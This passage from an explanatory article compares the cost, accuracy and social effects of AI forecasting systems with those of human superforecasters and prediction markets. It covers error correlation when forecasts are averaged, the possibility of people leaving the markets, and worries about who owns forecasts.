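| Superforecaster team | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | Weeks | Almost any |
| Prediction market | Free to look up | Immediate, if a market exists | Mostly subjects of wide interest |
| AI system (FutureSearch) | $8 | Five minutes | Almost any |

The figures for people and for the AI system come from Alexander's essays of July and November 2026. They are based on one user's estimates and a single purchase, so they are only a rough guide. At these prices, one $10,000 human forecast costs as much as 1,250 AI forecasts at $8 each, enough to run the same question every day for more than three years.

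Such a price gap changes what people use forecasts for. Few readers of a news story about a new charity would hire a team to estimate its chances of success, but some might spend $8 on an AI forecast. The gap also raises the standard human forecasters have to meet. If a human team and an AI system are equally accurate and their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, averaging them lowers the Brier score by only 0.0025. That might be worth $10,000 to a government planning for a war, but not to most clients. For another $8, they could average in a second AI system instead, and the gain would depend on how much the two systems' errors differ.

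### If people stop forecasting

AI systems currently get part of their accuracy from people, whose trades help set the market prices the systems use as inputs. If people stopped trading, the systems would have to produce that information themselves.

Alexander advises ordinary people to stop betting on prediction markets, because they will lose to AI. Bots seem to have made easy profits there. One founder told Alexander of turning $35 into $2 million on the market Kalshi in seven months, and said it couldn't happen again because the easy money was gone and rivals had similar systems. But traders can only win what others lose. Alexander expects sports fans to keep losing, and their losses would fund accurate prices on football but perhaps not on drug trials or treaties. A sponsor could subsidise those markets, and cheap AI would make this more affordable, since a $1,000 prize too small to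 tempt a professional into weeks of research might attract many bots.

In the July essay, Alexander imagines hundreds of AI agents betting on each question and driving the error down to the theoretical minimum. This would work only if they made different mistakes. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the squared error of their average is *r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n* times that of one forecaster. At a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters reduce the squared error to 82% of one forecaster's, and a thousand reduce it only to 80%. At 0.3, ten forecasters reduce it to 37%. Most forecasting systems run on models from a handful of companies, and Metaculus's large teams of bots did no better than small ones.

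People could supply some of the missing variety, but nobody has reliably measured how much. They may supply less than before because they can now use AI for their own research.

Markets would still have a use if everyone relied on AI. Two people's AI systems may disagree about whether a politician will govern well, and each person may suspect the other's system of bias. Alexander thinks a market price could settle such disputes because no single company owns it and because the better forecaster will win the other's money.

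### What professional forecasters expect

Good Judgment maintains that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters and AI together. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, argues that when data is sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". That describes a statistical model fitted to past sales or conflict deaths, but it is a weaker objection to a language-model forecaster, which can read the latest news. People also learn from the past. By July 2026, Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters even on ForecastBench's market questions, though the system could see the market price.

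Averaging two equally good forecasters helps whenever their errors differ, so the case for combining people and AI doesn't depend on Hatch's argument. A proper test would compare superforecasters who use AI with the best AI alone. Metaculus's tournament comes close, since its Pros may use AI tools. Wilson reported a near-tie for the summer, so any advantage the Pros gained over AI alone by working with AI was too small to see in that result.

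Others in the field, such as Alexander and de Neufville, moved quickly during 2026 towards the view that AI is catching up or has caught up. In November, Alexander expected even ordinary chatbots to match the best human forecasters by the end of the year. Tetlock and Gardner ended *Superforecasting* in 2015 with much the same expectation as Good Judgment's. At the Harvard panel in June 2026, Tetlock said it was strange to work so hard on improving human probability estimates when AI may soon match or pass the best human forecasters.

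Harford worries about who will own the forecasts. Some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that produce them, and a forecast can shape the future as well as describe it. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who points out that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A single trusted forecast would also reach everyone at once. In Gardner's example, if every investor's AI predicts a crash on Friday, the investors will all try to sell on Thursday and the crash will come early.

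Harford also argues that making a forecast is useful in itself. An organisation that buys a probability misses the discussion between its experts and its decision-makers, just as someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. People who must act on a forecast therefore have a reason to try making one themselves, even if machines are more accurate.
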